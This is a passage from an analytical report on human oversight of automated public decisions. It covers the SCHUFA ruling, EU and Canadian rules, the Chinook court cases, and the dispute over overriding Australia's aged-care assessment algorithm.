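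Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies if three conditions hold, and the court found that all three did.

1. **There is a decision.** The court read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score.
2. **It is based solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's software produced the score without anyone's involvement.
3. **It has legal effects on the person, or affects her in a similarly significant way.** The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases if the score is too low.

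The court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring, and the bank generally would not have the information to explain it.

The court treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so it applies even if the person never invokes it. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Public authorities will mostly depend on authorisation by law. Article 22 does not specify the safeguards such a law must provide, but the court held that they must include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express a view and to challenge the decision.

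As Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. The same score might be only information to a lender whose staff examined each application properly. An authority therefore can't avoid Article 22 by labelling its tool advisory. It has to know how its staff use the output, which it could find out with a test like the one with 400 applications.

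How the ruling applies within a single authority is less clear. SCHUFA produced the score and someone else used it, whereas the rent-support office runs its own model and could explain both the recommendation and the decision, so the court's concern about missing information is weaker there. But a recommendation that almost always leads to refusal affects a tenant at least as much as a credit score affects a borrower, so a careful office would assume that the ruling covers it. More simply, the office might fall under Article 22 if its officials only rubber-stamp the recommendation. British guidance from before the law there changed in 2025 warned that rubber-stamping does not exempt a decision from the article.

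### A model that chooses whom to review

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a machine-learning model much earlier in the process, to help select claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department says its staff will always decide the selected cases.

This looks more like a real human decision than the bank's refusal in SCHUFA, because the reviewer can obtain documents that the model never had and that can show the claim was correct. But the model still helps determine who is reviewed. The Government of Canada lists launching an investigation into someone's conduct as itself an administrative decision, so under its approach the selection would need safeguards even if the later decision on payment had no flaws.

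In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it. The SCHUFA ruling does not bind British courts because it came after Brexit. If a model selects a claimant for review and nobody considers that choice before the review begins, the selection has no human involvement. Whether the selection is significant enough for the Act's protections depends on how the review affects the claimant, which can range from a minor burden, such as a request for one missing document, to something more serious, such as a suspended payment.

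The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, says only 21% of reviews find payment errors. That figure does not measure the new model. A fair test would compare how often reviews find errors in claims the model flags and in claims picked at random. The group also says earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from outside the UK.

Staff cannot correct a skewed selection of cases, even if they decide every case correctly. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 claimants, and 100 in each group have an error in their claim. The model sends 400 people from the first group for review and 100 from the second, and its choices within each group are no better than random. Staff who make no mistakes will find about 40 errors in the first group and 10 in the second. If the department then trains the model on those totals alone, the first group will appear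 four times as prone to error. The DWP keeps some selection criteria confidential, which makes such a pattern hard for claimants to discover.

### What the EU and Canada require of the person in charge

The EU's AI Act regulates both AI tools and the people who oversee them. Its high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to assess who is eligible for essential benefits. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or reverse it in any particular case.

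Article 26 puts duties on the deployer, here the authority. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. To the extent that the authority controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose, which matters for unfamiliar cases like the fisherman's.

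These high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 22 of the GDPR applies in the meantime.

Neither article of the AI Act establishes who has the legal power to decide. A rent-support caseworker with good training and a working override button could satisfy both articles but still have no legal power to grant hardship support.

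Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department scores each system's likely impact before using it, and the score determines how much human involvement the system needs. The table gives the version of the rules that the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat adopted in 2023.

| Impact level | Likely effects | Who may take the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
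| I | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system | No special approval |
| II | Moderate, probably reversible and short-term | The system | No special approval |
| III | High, hard to reverse and ongoing | A human, with set points for human intervention along the way | The deputy head of the department |
| IV | Very high, irreversible and perpetual | A human, with set points for human intervention along the way | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

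The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed letting people override the system at every level. Departments would have to record overrides and use them to find faults, and an assistant deputy minister would approve systems at the two lower levels. The government amended the directive in June 2025, and its *Progress on AI in government* lists stronger senior-level accountability and better testing and monitoring among the improvements.

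Impact levels are a sensible way to ration officials' time, since a wrong decision that an office can reverse next week does less harm than a deportation. But they are a poor guide to whether a case is in scope. A hardship payment of 20 a month might be a Level I decision even though the Act reserves it for the director, while a life-changing pension may depend only on a date of birth. The levels also apply to systems, so one with a low rating can still receive a case with serious consequences for one person.

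The directive does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency. According to an overview on Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by law firms, government policies of this kind are not legally binding, but a department's failure to follow the directive could help a court conclude that a decision was unreasonable.

### What Canadian courts look at

Canada's Federal Court has heard a series of challenges to Chinook, a Microsoft Excel-based tool that immigration officers use to view and process applications. The immigration department says that Chinook does not use AI and does not make or recommend decisions. But one of its modules offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal that they can adapt, according to Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

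The first important case was *Haghshenas* (2023), in which an applicant blamed AI for the refusal of his work permit. Justice Brown found that a visa officer had made the decision, and held that its reasonableness did not depend on whether the officer had used AI. He had little evidence about the tool, Chinook, and CILA's *Federal Court of Canada jurisprudence on the use of assisted decision-making tools* notes that nobody had briefed the court on how it worked. He also accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, which the department denies.

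Karas and Asadi (2026), in *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*, trace how the court developed this approach:

- In *Raja* (2023), the applicant lost because he had no evidence that Chinook had made the officer overlook anything important.
- In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes were mostly stock phrases that seemed to come from Chinook. The judge said that stock phrases are not automatically improper, but set the refusal aside because the reasoning was illogical.
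- In *Khosravi* (2023), a student had explained her study plan and change of career in some detail, and the officer's reasons did not meaningfully respond. The judge did not find that Chinook had caused this, but warned that a decision may be unreasonable if a tool gives the officer a truncated view of the application.
- In *Mehrara* (2024), the applicants won because the officer doubted a study plan without answering detailed evidence in its favour. Their claim that Chinook had fettered the officer failed as speculative.

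The court thus judges the officer's reasons and mostly does not review the process behind them. This is practical because judges can read reasons but can't observe an officer's thinking. It also catches real failures, since an officer who had properly read the study plan in *Khosravi* would probably have mentioned it.

The method works only if bad decisions come with bad reasons. Stock phrases in a refusal are easy to recognise, but a language model can write a paragraph that mentions the applicant's degree, employer and career plans even if no officer has thought about them. As drafting tools improve, well-written reasons will become weaker evidence that the person who signed them made the decision.

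Applicants may then have to prove how the officer used the tool, which is difficult if the department does not keep the records. In *Mehrara*, the judge did not need the missing Chinook material to decide the case, but cautioned that systematically deleting such material may not be best practice. Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI* suggests that *Pjetracaj*, a 2025 case, may begin a requirement for "clear evidence" about the use of AI. Such a requirement would be hard to defend if the authority had deleted the evidence. An office that wants to rely on its officials' signatures should therefore keep a record of what the tool showed them.

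### The case for the official who signs

Most of these rules assume that a particular person ought to decide. The obvious candidate is the official who signs, and the argument for her has three premises:

1. The law gives her the power to decide.
2. She has better information about the case than the tool, or can get it.
3. She is really free to depart from the recommendation.

If all three are true of an out-of-scope case, her judgement should prevail over the recommendation.

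The first premise, about legal power, is true for ordinary income decisions at the rent-support office but false for hardship decisions. It also doesn't explain why the law should give that power to a person. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq examines the usual grounds for a general right to a human decision and finds them inadequate. He would prefer a right to a well-calibrated machine decision.

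Huq has a good point about in-scope cases. A tenant with a steady wage gains little if a caseworker redoes a sum the tool already got right, and she may wait longer for the result. But checking a machine's calibration requires similar cases with known answers. There were no similar cases for the fisherman, and nobody knew the right answer for the energy grant, so the right Huq recommends is not available in either case. His argument supports fewer human decisions overall, but not leaving these two to the tool.

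Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai, in *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), object to comparing machines with an idealised official. Human decision-makers get tired, hold prejudices and often can't accurately explain their own reasoning, so an authority should compare the tool with the officials it actually has. Most of the bail judges described earlier, for example, made worse decisions when they overrode the algorithm.

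An official who does worse than the tool on average may still do better on cases outside the tool's scope, because she can telephone the tenant. She loses this advantage if she has no time to telephone or would not know what to ask.

In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020), the computer scientist Reuben Binns gives a different reason for human judgement. He argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide individual justice, the idea that an authority should assess each case on its own merits instead of generalising from other cases. A model trained on old files can divide people into ever finer groups, but it still treats each person as a member of a group.

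Coglianese and Lai could answer that officials generalise too. A caseworker who has met ten dishonest landlords will probably doubt the eleventh. Binns's argument still holds if it is about what officials are able to do. The director can recognise that the tenant's letter about her dying sister matters, even if no earlier case involved anything like it.

The argument is harder to make against language models, which can discuss a letter like that sensibly. Someone who thinks individual justice only requires a response to the particular facts may eventually have to accept that software can provide it. Similarly, officials' better information is a reason for them to decide only as long as they have it. But the argument that individual justice requires a person to take responsibility for judging another person does not depend on how good the software is.

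**Real freedom to depart.** Ben Green raises the most practical objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveys 41 policies. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines "meaningful", but they suggest that the overseer should have the authority to disagree, understand how the tool works, and consider all the relevant information.

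Green argues that the research supports none of these approaches. An authority can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by giving a human a nominal role, and officials who do have discretion often override the tool in harmful ways. He also worries that the promise of oversight makes bad tools look acceptable. An authority can answer every criticism by pointing to the official who signed the decision, even if she can't do what the policy expects.

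He would require an agency to explain in writing, before using a tool, why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, and to produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could not use the tool without approval. An agency could not justify an unsuitable tool by adding a human overseer.

This is a better starting point than simply trusting the official. For the rent-support office, it would mean testing before launch whether caseworkers catch invented files with unpaid wages, and giving them more than 18 seconds per file if they don't. But Green's evidence is mostly about how officials use recommendations in general, and approval in advance cannot deal with a case that nobody foresaw. Even a tool that has passed a public review will eventually be given a case like the energy grant, and a person with the power to decide will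 then have to deal with it.

The argument for letting the signing official decide therefore holds only where somebody has checked that she has the power and knowledge to do so and is free to disagree with the AI. If she lacks the power or the knowledge, the case should go to someone who has both. If she isn't free to disagree, a colleague under the same pressure won't be either, so the office has to change its targets or its approval rules.

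### Do overrides treat like cases unequally?

One could argue that even correct overrides are unfair, because two caseworkers may decide identical files differently, whereas a tool gives both files the same recommendation.

Suppose 100 fishermen each earn 15,000 a year and qualify for rent support, but the model recommends refusing them all. The office's five caseworkers handle 20 files each, and two of them notice the problem and override its recommendation, so 40 fishermen get support and 60 do not. Without overrides, the office would have treated all 100 equally and wrongly refused every one.

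The 60 have a legitimate complaint, but the remedy is to give them support too. An office can do this if caseworkers record the reason for each override and someone searches for other files with the same feature. The inequality then lasts only until the office finds the others.

The objection is stronger where the law leaves officials a choice. If one official grants hardship support and another refuses it to a tenant in the same circumstances, both decisions may be lawful, so there is no error for an appeal to correct. Publishing a guideline or giving the power to fewer people can reduce such differences. The director could also use a model trained on past hardship decisions as a check, and explain in writing any decision that departs from its recommendation.

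### Matching the decision-maker to the case

Different kinds of uncertainty call for different people. The table gives a starting point.

| What is uncertain | Who should settle it | At the rent-support office |
|---|---|---|
| The facts are unusual, but the law is clear | A caseworker who holds the power to decide | Working out the fisherman's yearly income |
| The law leaves a choice between lawful outcomes | The official to whom the law or a delegation gives that choice | The director considers a plea of hardship |
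| Officials doubt what the law means | A specialist or the legal unit, for the whole office | Whether a woman who rents a room from her mother is a "tenant" |
| The claimant and the office dispute what the law means | A tribunal or court | A tenant appeals because the office counted her energy grant as income |
| Nobody has the power to do what the office wants | The legislature | Letting the software issue refusals without a caseworker |

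The legal unit only interprets the law. It normally has no power to grant or refuse support, so the caseworker applies its answer to the tenant's facts and signs the decision. A court's interpretation has more authority, which is one reason it matters that judges make the decisions there. Canadian guidelines for judges, described in the Mondaq overview, forbid judges to delegate decision-making authority to anyone, including a computer program. Canada's Federal Court has also promised not to use AI in making its judgments and orders without first consulting the public.

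In practice, one case may need both the caseworker and the legal unit. The case of the tenant with the bankrupt employer seems to belong with the caseworker, who can confirm by telephone that four months' wages never arrived. If the Act defines income as money received, she can finish the case. If the Act does not define income, someone has to decide whether it includes wages owed but not paid. That is a legal question, so the caseworker should send it to the legal unit while she collects the bank statements.

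For the fisherman with 19,600 from his boat and an energy grant of 700, the caseworker establishes his income from the boat, the legal unit considers whether the grant counts as income, and the director considers hardship in case it does. Asking the director first would be quicker than taking these steps in order. If she would grant hardship support to a man with 20,300, the fisherman should receive support whether or not the grant counts, and he need not wait for the legal unit.

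Suppose a man lives on a boat and pays a mooring fee. Everyone in the office agrees that he badly needs help but is not a "tenant". The director cannot use the hardship power, which covers only tenants above the income limit. Only Parliament can extend the scheme, and that could take years, so a referral would harm him. The office should refuse him promptly and give its reasons, because he may be able to persuade a tribunal that the office has misread "tenant". It should also report the gap to the ministry.

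### Who decides what kind of case it is?

Officials will sometimes disagree about what kind of question a case raises. A caseworker may think that the woman renting from her mother raises a question of fact (does she really pay?), while a lawyer may think it is one of law (can an informal family arrangement be a tenancy?). It helps to ask whether they could still disagree about the answer if they agreed on every fact. If not, the caseworker should find out the facts. If so, the next question is whether the law has one correct meaning here or leaves the authority a choice.

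The detector should not make the final decision on how a case is classified. It can send a case to a person, but if it could also classify a case as ordinary, nobody would review the cases it misses. The caseworker is better placed to judge, but she also has many other files to handle, and may call a case legal to get rid of it or factual to avoid a delay.

A workable rule would let a caseworker send any case to the legal unit with a sentence of explanation, and require the unit to answer any legal argument that a claimant raises. Only the legal unit could send the case back, and it must give its reason in writing. This will send some easy cases to lawyers, but the office can limit the extra work by grouping cases that raise the same point. If 300 files depend on one question and a lawyer spends 16 hours on it, that is just over three minutes per file. Leaving each caseworker to answer it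 alone would take longer and produce several different answers.

The director may disagree with the legal unit. The decision is hers, but she is not entitled to choose a reading for its lower cost when she has been told it is wrong. She can ask for an outside opinion and should keep both opinions on file. Robodebt shows the danger of leaving unwelcome advice in draft. Neither the director nor the legal unit can settle the matter for good, because an authority cannot give itself power by classifying a case as within its power. If a tenant challenges the classification, a court decides.

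### While the claimant waits

Reaching the right decision-maker can take more than five years, which is too long for someone like a tenant whose landlord is waiting for an answer. OQ complained about SCHUFA to the data-protection authority in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, the German court referred its questions to the CJEU in October 2021, and the CJEU answered them in December 2023. The German court then still had to decide her case.

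The office therefore needs an interim rule. Someone who already receives support should normally keep it until the office decides. For a new applicant, the choice depends on which mistake is worse. Suppose, as before, that wrongly refusing a poor tenant is three times as bad as wrongly granting support, and let p be the probability that she qualifies. The expected harm is 3p if the office withholds support and 1 − p if it pays, so paying is better when p is above 25%. On an open legal question, p can only be a lawyer's estimate, but a lawyer can often say whether a tenant's chances are better than one in four.

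An office may make provisional payments only if its Act allows them, and Parliament should provide this power before the office needs it. The tenant must also know whether she would have to repay the money if she turns out not to qualify. If she would, the payment is a loan, and a cautious tenant might reasonably decline it.

The decision also needs a deadline, because in many systems a claimant can appeal only once there is a decision. An office that kept referring a case from one unit to another could leave her with no support and nothing to challenge. When the deadline passes, the official with the power to decide should adopt the best available reading of the law and tell the claimant that the legal point is unsettled. The office should also list everyone it refuses on that point, so that if a court later disagrees, it can reopen all of those cases, including those that were never appealed.

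## Australia's aged-care assessment tool and the power to override

In Australia's home-care scheme for older people, an official can be certain that a recommendation is wrong and have no power to replace it. An assessor visits or telephones the older person and enters the answers into a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), which calculates how much funded care the person will get. The program applies written rules, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, which runs it, denies that it is AI, according to HelloCare (2025). The dispute over overriding it would be much the same if it were a trained model, because the dispute is about what an official may do with an output she believes is wrong.

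### From an interview to a funding level

The scheme, Support at Home, started on 1 November 2025, when the Aged Care Act 2024 took effect. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026) lists eight levels of ongoing care, each with a quarterly budget, and three short-term classifications, including one for people with three months or less to live. The lowest level is worth A$10,731 a year and the highest A$78,106, according to an expert commentary in the Hindustan Times, *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening*. Placing a person one level too high or too low changes their funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year.

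Internal emails and guidance that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law explain how answers become a level:

1. The assessor works through the questions and, where needed, uses one or more of 11 clinically validated tests, on matters such as mobility, memory and continence.
2. The program rates what the person can do without help.
3. It takes account of how well the person's needs are already being met, for example by a husband who cooks.
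4. It adjusts for "compounding factors" that make this person's care more complex than that of others with similar abilities and help.
5. It produces one of the eight levels, a place in a more basic home-support programme, or a finding that the person is not eligible for ongoing support.

A separate algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how long the wait for care will be.

The Aged Care Rules 2025 set out the criteria for steps 2 and 3, but not the regression equations used in step 4. A regression equation is a formula with weights estimated from data, so describing the program as "written rules" is accurate but incomplete. In an October 2025 email, an official argued that independent experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model". Regression equations are not black boxes, but experts can't check the result without having the equations.

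Formally, a human assessment delegate approves access to care under section 65 of the Act and decides the level under section 78. But section 78 decisions must follow the criteria in the Rules, and the department reads rule 81-10 as allowing only the level that the program produces. On that reading, the delegate has no discretion, like the rent-support caseworker faced with an income of 22,000, so the rule against fettering discretion doesn't apply. The department's guidance still calls the output a "recommendation", but tells assessors that they must accept it.

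### How assessors lost the override

HelloCare reports that a departmental guide from May 2025 let assessors accept or adjust the tool's result. But *What are human assessors good for*, in The Medical Republic, reports that a Senate hearing heard the decision to remove the override was made in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget of May 2024. If so, the guide described a power that the government had already decided to remove a year earlier.

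On 31 October 2025, the day before the scheme started, the department issued a new edition of its assessment manual. The manual allows assessors to use an override only to recommend a short-term pathway (restorative care, end-of-life care or transition care) or residential care. They may not use an override to move someone from level 3 to level 4. The department made no exception for First Nations people, but told assessors to consider culturally appropriate tests.

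The override function stayed in the software. An assessor who uses it must enter a reason, and the department told assessment organisations that it would monitor overrides and raise improper ones with them when managing their contracts. The department promised to be supportive at first, but an assessor whose employer depends on the contract would probably be reluctant to override the tool.

In *Senate Speech*, Senator Paul Scarr (2026) objected that rule 81-10 doesn't mention overriding. That omission doesn't help assessors much, because if a rule defines who belongs in level 3, a delegate who assigns such a person to level 4 breaks the rule whether or not it mentions overrides. Scarr's stronger complaint was that nobody had suggested to the committee that examined the Rules, on which he sat, that guidelines would prevent assessors from overruling the result.

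### What the 2023 trial tested

The department usually answers doubts about accuracy by citing the amount of data it used to build the algorithm. The data came from 22,002 assessments, collected in a three-month trial that began in April 2023. The department then hired Taylor Fry, a consultancy, to review the data.

Taylor Fry mainly considered whether the data were good enough to build a system that would run alongside human funding decisions in 2024–25. It did not review the modelling, and it excluded from its scope the question of whether the system would perform well enough "to remove the role of a human decision-maker in the funding decision". It understood at the time that the department would decide what role humans would have after substantial testing. Taylor Fry considered it prudent to run such a system for a period with no direct effect on funding, and urged the department to validate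 the data further.

The review also found gaps in the data. Fewer than 3% of the people assessed took each of the tests for urinary incontinence, faecal incontinence and depression, so each test had at most 660 results. Taylor Fry thought this was probably because few people met the criteria for taking them. Assessors also rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial, until the department reminded them to. One of the cognition tests was the Kimberley Indigenous Cognitive Assessment, the kind of test that the department now offers First Nations people in place of an override.

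The department also cites more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25, which it used to revise the algorithm. If the government decided to remove the override before the 2024–25 budget, these assessments can't have been the evidence for that decision, because they hadn't been done yet. In *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, Liao reports evidence to the Senate that the algorithm was never trialled before the rollout. This can be true even though there was a trial in 2023, because that trial tested the questions and supplied data for building an algorithm, not whether the finished algorithm gives people the right level.

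Such a test would follow people after the assessment to see what care they needed and whether the care they received worked. According to the expert commentary, there is no public evidence of one. Instead, experts estimated how much support people would need based on their answers. An assessor who disagrees with the program is therefore disagreeing with other experts' estimates for people with similar answers, and neither she nor they can cite results to support their judgment.

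The commentary adds that errors across the 11 tests compound. If each test were independently right 95% of the time, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people. This calculation overstates the problem because an assessor uses only the tests a person needs, and a small error in one test may leave the level unchanged.

### Consistency and clinical judgement

The government's best argument is that money for aged care is limited, so people with the same needs should get the same amount. Overrides could give one person more than another because of a generous assessor or a persuasive relative. The bail study described earlier also gives some reason to doubt that officials' overrides would improve decisions.

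The government's cost estimate is less convincing. Aged Care Minister Sam Rae claimed that a bill to restore the override would cost between $6 billion and $11 billion and make people wait about five months longer for care. Egan (2026) calls these figures unsubstantiated in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*. Rae expected his own alternative to apply only to a "small number of people".

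A rough calculation shows how far apart these claims are. Neighbouring levels differ by an average of $9,625 a year. If the lower estimate covered four years and were spent entirely on moving people up one level, it would pay for about 156,000 people each year. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* puts the number of people on ongoing packages in June 2026 at more than 390,000, so about 40% of them would move up. Both claims could be true only if assessors overrode the program far more often than it failed to fit the case.

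Money may not have been the immediate constraint either. HeadTopics reports that an MP, Rebekha Sharkie, said the government underspent by $1.4 billion in the last financial year, and that Rae blamed care providers' limited capacity. But if carers' time is scarce, approving a higher level of help for one person could still lengthen the wait for others, and more than 106,000 people were already waiting for their approved level.

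Assessors argue from what they see when they meet the person, whereas the program has only the answers. Motor neurone disease is the clearest example because it can progress quickly, and Liao reports that the tool repeatedly underestimated the urgency of such cases. MND Australia's *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) called for an inquiry into the algorithm, not only into complaints. Ageing Australia, which represents providers, says it has over 150 examples of incorrect results, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*. Providers earn more when clients have higher funding, and the examples are not a random sample, but an investigator could use them as a starting point.

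Lynda Henderson, who helped design the assessment, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm. At a hearing, Senator David Pocock asked officials what assessors were for if they could not change the result, and was told they were there to run the tool. When results look wrong, the department attributes them to what assessors entered, according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. That may be right in some cases, but in others the answers are correct and the level is still too low, so the assessor is blamed for a result she could not change.

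Consistency does not justify the tool's results if it assigns everyone with motor neurone disease the same inadequate level of support. The same applies to the rent-support model, which would have refused all 100 fishermen.

### Why the review figures are not an error rate

An older person who disagrees with the level has 28 days from receiving the notice to ask the department to reconsider. Liao reports 989 requests since November 2025, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of the 989.

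| Outcome | Requests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmed | 92 | Whether the level met the person's needs, or only followed from the Rules |
| Varied or set aside | 132 | Whether the fault lay in the algorithm, in the answers or in facts that emerged later |
| Withdrawn | 215 | Whether people were satisfied, had a new assessment or gave up |
| No legal standing | 102 | Whether the level was right, since the request failed on another ground |
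| Not in the published breakdown | 65 | Everything |

Reviewers changed 59% of the 224 decisions they either affirmed or changed, but only 22% of all finalised requests. People who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a bad result, so neither figure measures the tool's error rate. The count of 989 also doesn't show that few results were wrong, because many older people are too ill to object.

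A reviewer is presumably bound by rule 81-10 as well. If an assessor recorded everything correctly and the Rules lead to level 3, the reviewer would have to affirm level 3, even if every clinician involved would have chosen level 5. Reviews are therefore good at finding wrong answers on the form but not faults in the criteria, which are the subject of the dispute.

### The Ombudsman's report

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, began investigating in April 2026. In *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the Australian Human Rights Commission supported the inquiry and called human oversight essential. Anderson published his report on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), he found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably and confirmed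 that current law gives assessors no authority to replace a result.

Several of his findings bear on the government's case:

- The trials and consultations that the department relied on concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.
- Public information did not adequately explain how answers produce a result, which made the tool a "technological black box". The department published details of the classification algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use them to reproduce a result.
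- The department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, one on explaining and publishing automated rules and the other on having a body to audit automated decisions.
- It had not checked whether all assessors held the clinical qualifications they were required to have, as UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair* reports.

The last finding is a problem for both sides, because the department's defence depends on assessors being skilled enough to enter good answers, and the case for an override depends on their being skilled enough to judge better than the program.

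Anderson also thought the department "did not, and may still not, understand key components of the legal framework", Orange City Life reports. He concluded that a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system was fair and consistent. He did not test whether the algorithm's clinical results were correct, or establish how often they were wrong. SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* describes one complaint in the report, from a family whose mother has a progressive neurological illness and faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Such a complaint shows how a wrong result could harm someone, but not how many people receive wrong results.

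The report therefore makes a strong case that nobody outside the department can verify the system and nobody at the assessment can correct it, but it is not evidence that the levels are generally too low.

One of Anderson's ten recommendations was a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision when the tool's result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only "noted" this. Parliament should be careful with the best-interests ground, because more funded care is in almost anyone's interests, and a delegate could use it to raise nearly every person's level. "Clinically inappropriate" is a narrower test that another clinician could check.

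### What each remedy would change

Suppose a woman has a fast-moving neurological disease. On the day of the assessment she can still dress herself and walk with a frame, and her husband does everything else for her. The answers in her assessment are all accurate, and the program gives her level 3. The assessor has seen this disease before and expects her to need level 6 within four months.

| Remedy | Position at the end of November 2026 | Effect on this woman's case |
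|---|---|---|
| Correcting answers after the assessment | Introduced during 2026 | None, because her answers are true |
| Priority pathway for motor neurone disease | Announced on 3 June 2026 | A shorter wait if she has that disease, but the same level |
| Override bill | Passed the Senate on 2 July 2026, not law | The assessor could raise her level or priority herself |
| Exceptional-circumstances route | Expected in January 2027 | The department could change the result if a delegate referred her case |
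| Independent review of both algorithms | Report due in the first half of 2027 | None now, though later applicants might get better criteria |

Delegates can send an assessment back if they spot an error. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* describes a further function for changing answers after the assessment. Both help correct plain mistakes. But if an assessor thinks the tool's level is too low and can change only the answers, she has a reason to record falsely that a woman cannot dress herself. The woman would get more care, but the department would lose the evidence that its criteria had failed. Child-welfare workers elsewhere have adjusted inputs in this way, as described earlier, though nothing shows that Australian assessors do.

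The override bill, sponsored by the Greens, the opposition Coalition and Pocock, would let qualified assessors overturn a result that understates a person's needs or priority. It would also require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and give a right of reassessment to anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 who believes the algorithm's result was wrong. Only Labor voted against the bill in the Senate, but it still has to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority. The Change.org petition *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide* accuses the government of blocking it there.

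The bill would help the woman fastest, since the person who noticed the problem could act on it the same day. Its weakness is that assessors could only raise levels, not lower ones that were too high, and they would face pressure from families but none from the people further back in the queue. Auditing a random sample of overrides would solve part of this, provided somebody also checked the assessors' qualifications.

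On the morning the bill passed, Rae announced that he would consult on letting delegates send exceptional cases to the System Governor, the secretary of the department, who could use their own discretion. In effect, this would give aged care a hardship power held by the most senior official, like the one in the rent-support Act. It would keep exceptions rare and let one office treat them alike, which suits the government's argument about consistency.

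The escalation procedure would also require more people to agree before a problem is fixed. The assessor would have to persuade a delegate who may never have met the woman, and the delegate would have to persuade the department. If each passed on 70% of the sound objections, about half would reach the department. If delegates referred 1% of 200,000 assessments a year, the secretary would face eight cases every working day, so in practice other officials would decide them. Anderson doubted that the procedure would be enough. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called it "a sensible approach" but, as Liao reports, wanted a clear way to appeal and a role for independent advocates. The simplest improvement would be to give the older person a right to ask for referral directly.

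In late November a Senate committee published an interim report on Support at Home with 19 recommendations, including an immediate change in the law to allow an override at the point of assessment. HeadTopics reports that senators from several parties supported this change, although the committee's chair, Penny Allman-Payne, belongs to a party that had sponsored the bill. Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026) adds that the committee blamed flawed scoring for severe delays in care. The recommendation adds political pressure, but the committee can't change the law alone.

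**The independent review** is the only one of these remedies that could show how often the tool is wrong. An earlier "rapid review", in June, covered only how the system sets priorities and left out human oversight, according to The Weekly SOURCE (2026). The new one will cover both funding levels and priorities. To measure the error rate, it would need clinicians to reassess a random sample of people without seeing the tool's result. With 1,000 people and disagreement in 10% of cases, the estimate would be accurate to within about two percentage points. People with progressive diseases would need a separate sample, because a random sample of 1,000 would include too few of them.

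Two clinicians should assess each person independently. If they disagree with each other more often than with the program, the government's worry about inconsistent assessors is justified, and a narrow route for exceptions may be enough. If they mostly agree with each other but not with the program, assessors should regain the power to override it.

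## Who is responsible when the decision is wrong

When the result of an aged-care assessment looks wrong, Australia's health department blames the assessors' answers, and assessors blame a program they can't overrule. Both may be right, because "responsible" can mean at least five things, and a different person may be responsible in each sense.

Suppose the tenant with the bankrupt employer calls the rent-support office about her four months of unpaid wages, and the person who answers adds a note to her file. The form doesn't show the missing pay, so the model recommends "refuse". A caseworker with 18 seconds for the file signs the refusal without opening the note, and the tenant loses her flat. A month earlier, the tool's owner (the manager who runs it for the office) had warned the director in writing that caseworkers no longer opened notes, but the director kept the target of 200 files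 an hour.

| Sense of "responsible" | Who it applies to here |
|---|---|
| Causing the error | The caseworker, by signing, but also the people who designed the form and the director who set the target |
| Having the task of preventing it | The caseworker, who should read the file, and the tool's owner, who should find and report faults |
| Deserving blame | Mostly the director, who ignored a warning |
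| Owing compensation | The authority, if the law gives the tenant a claim |
| Having to explain and correct | The reviewer, who replaces the decision, and the director, who must account for it and change the target |

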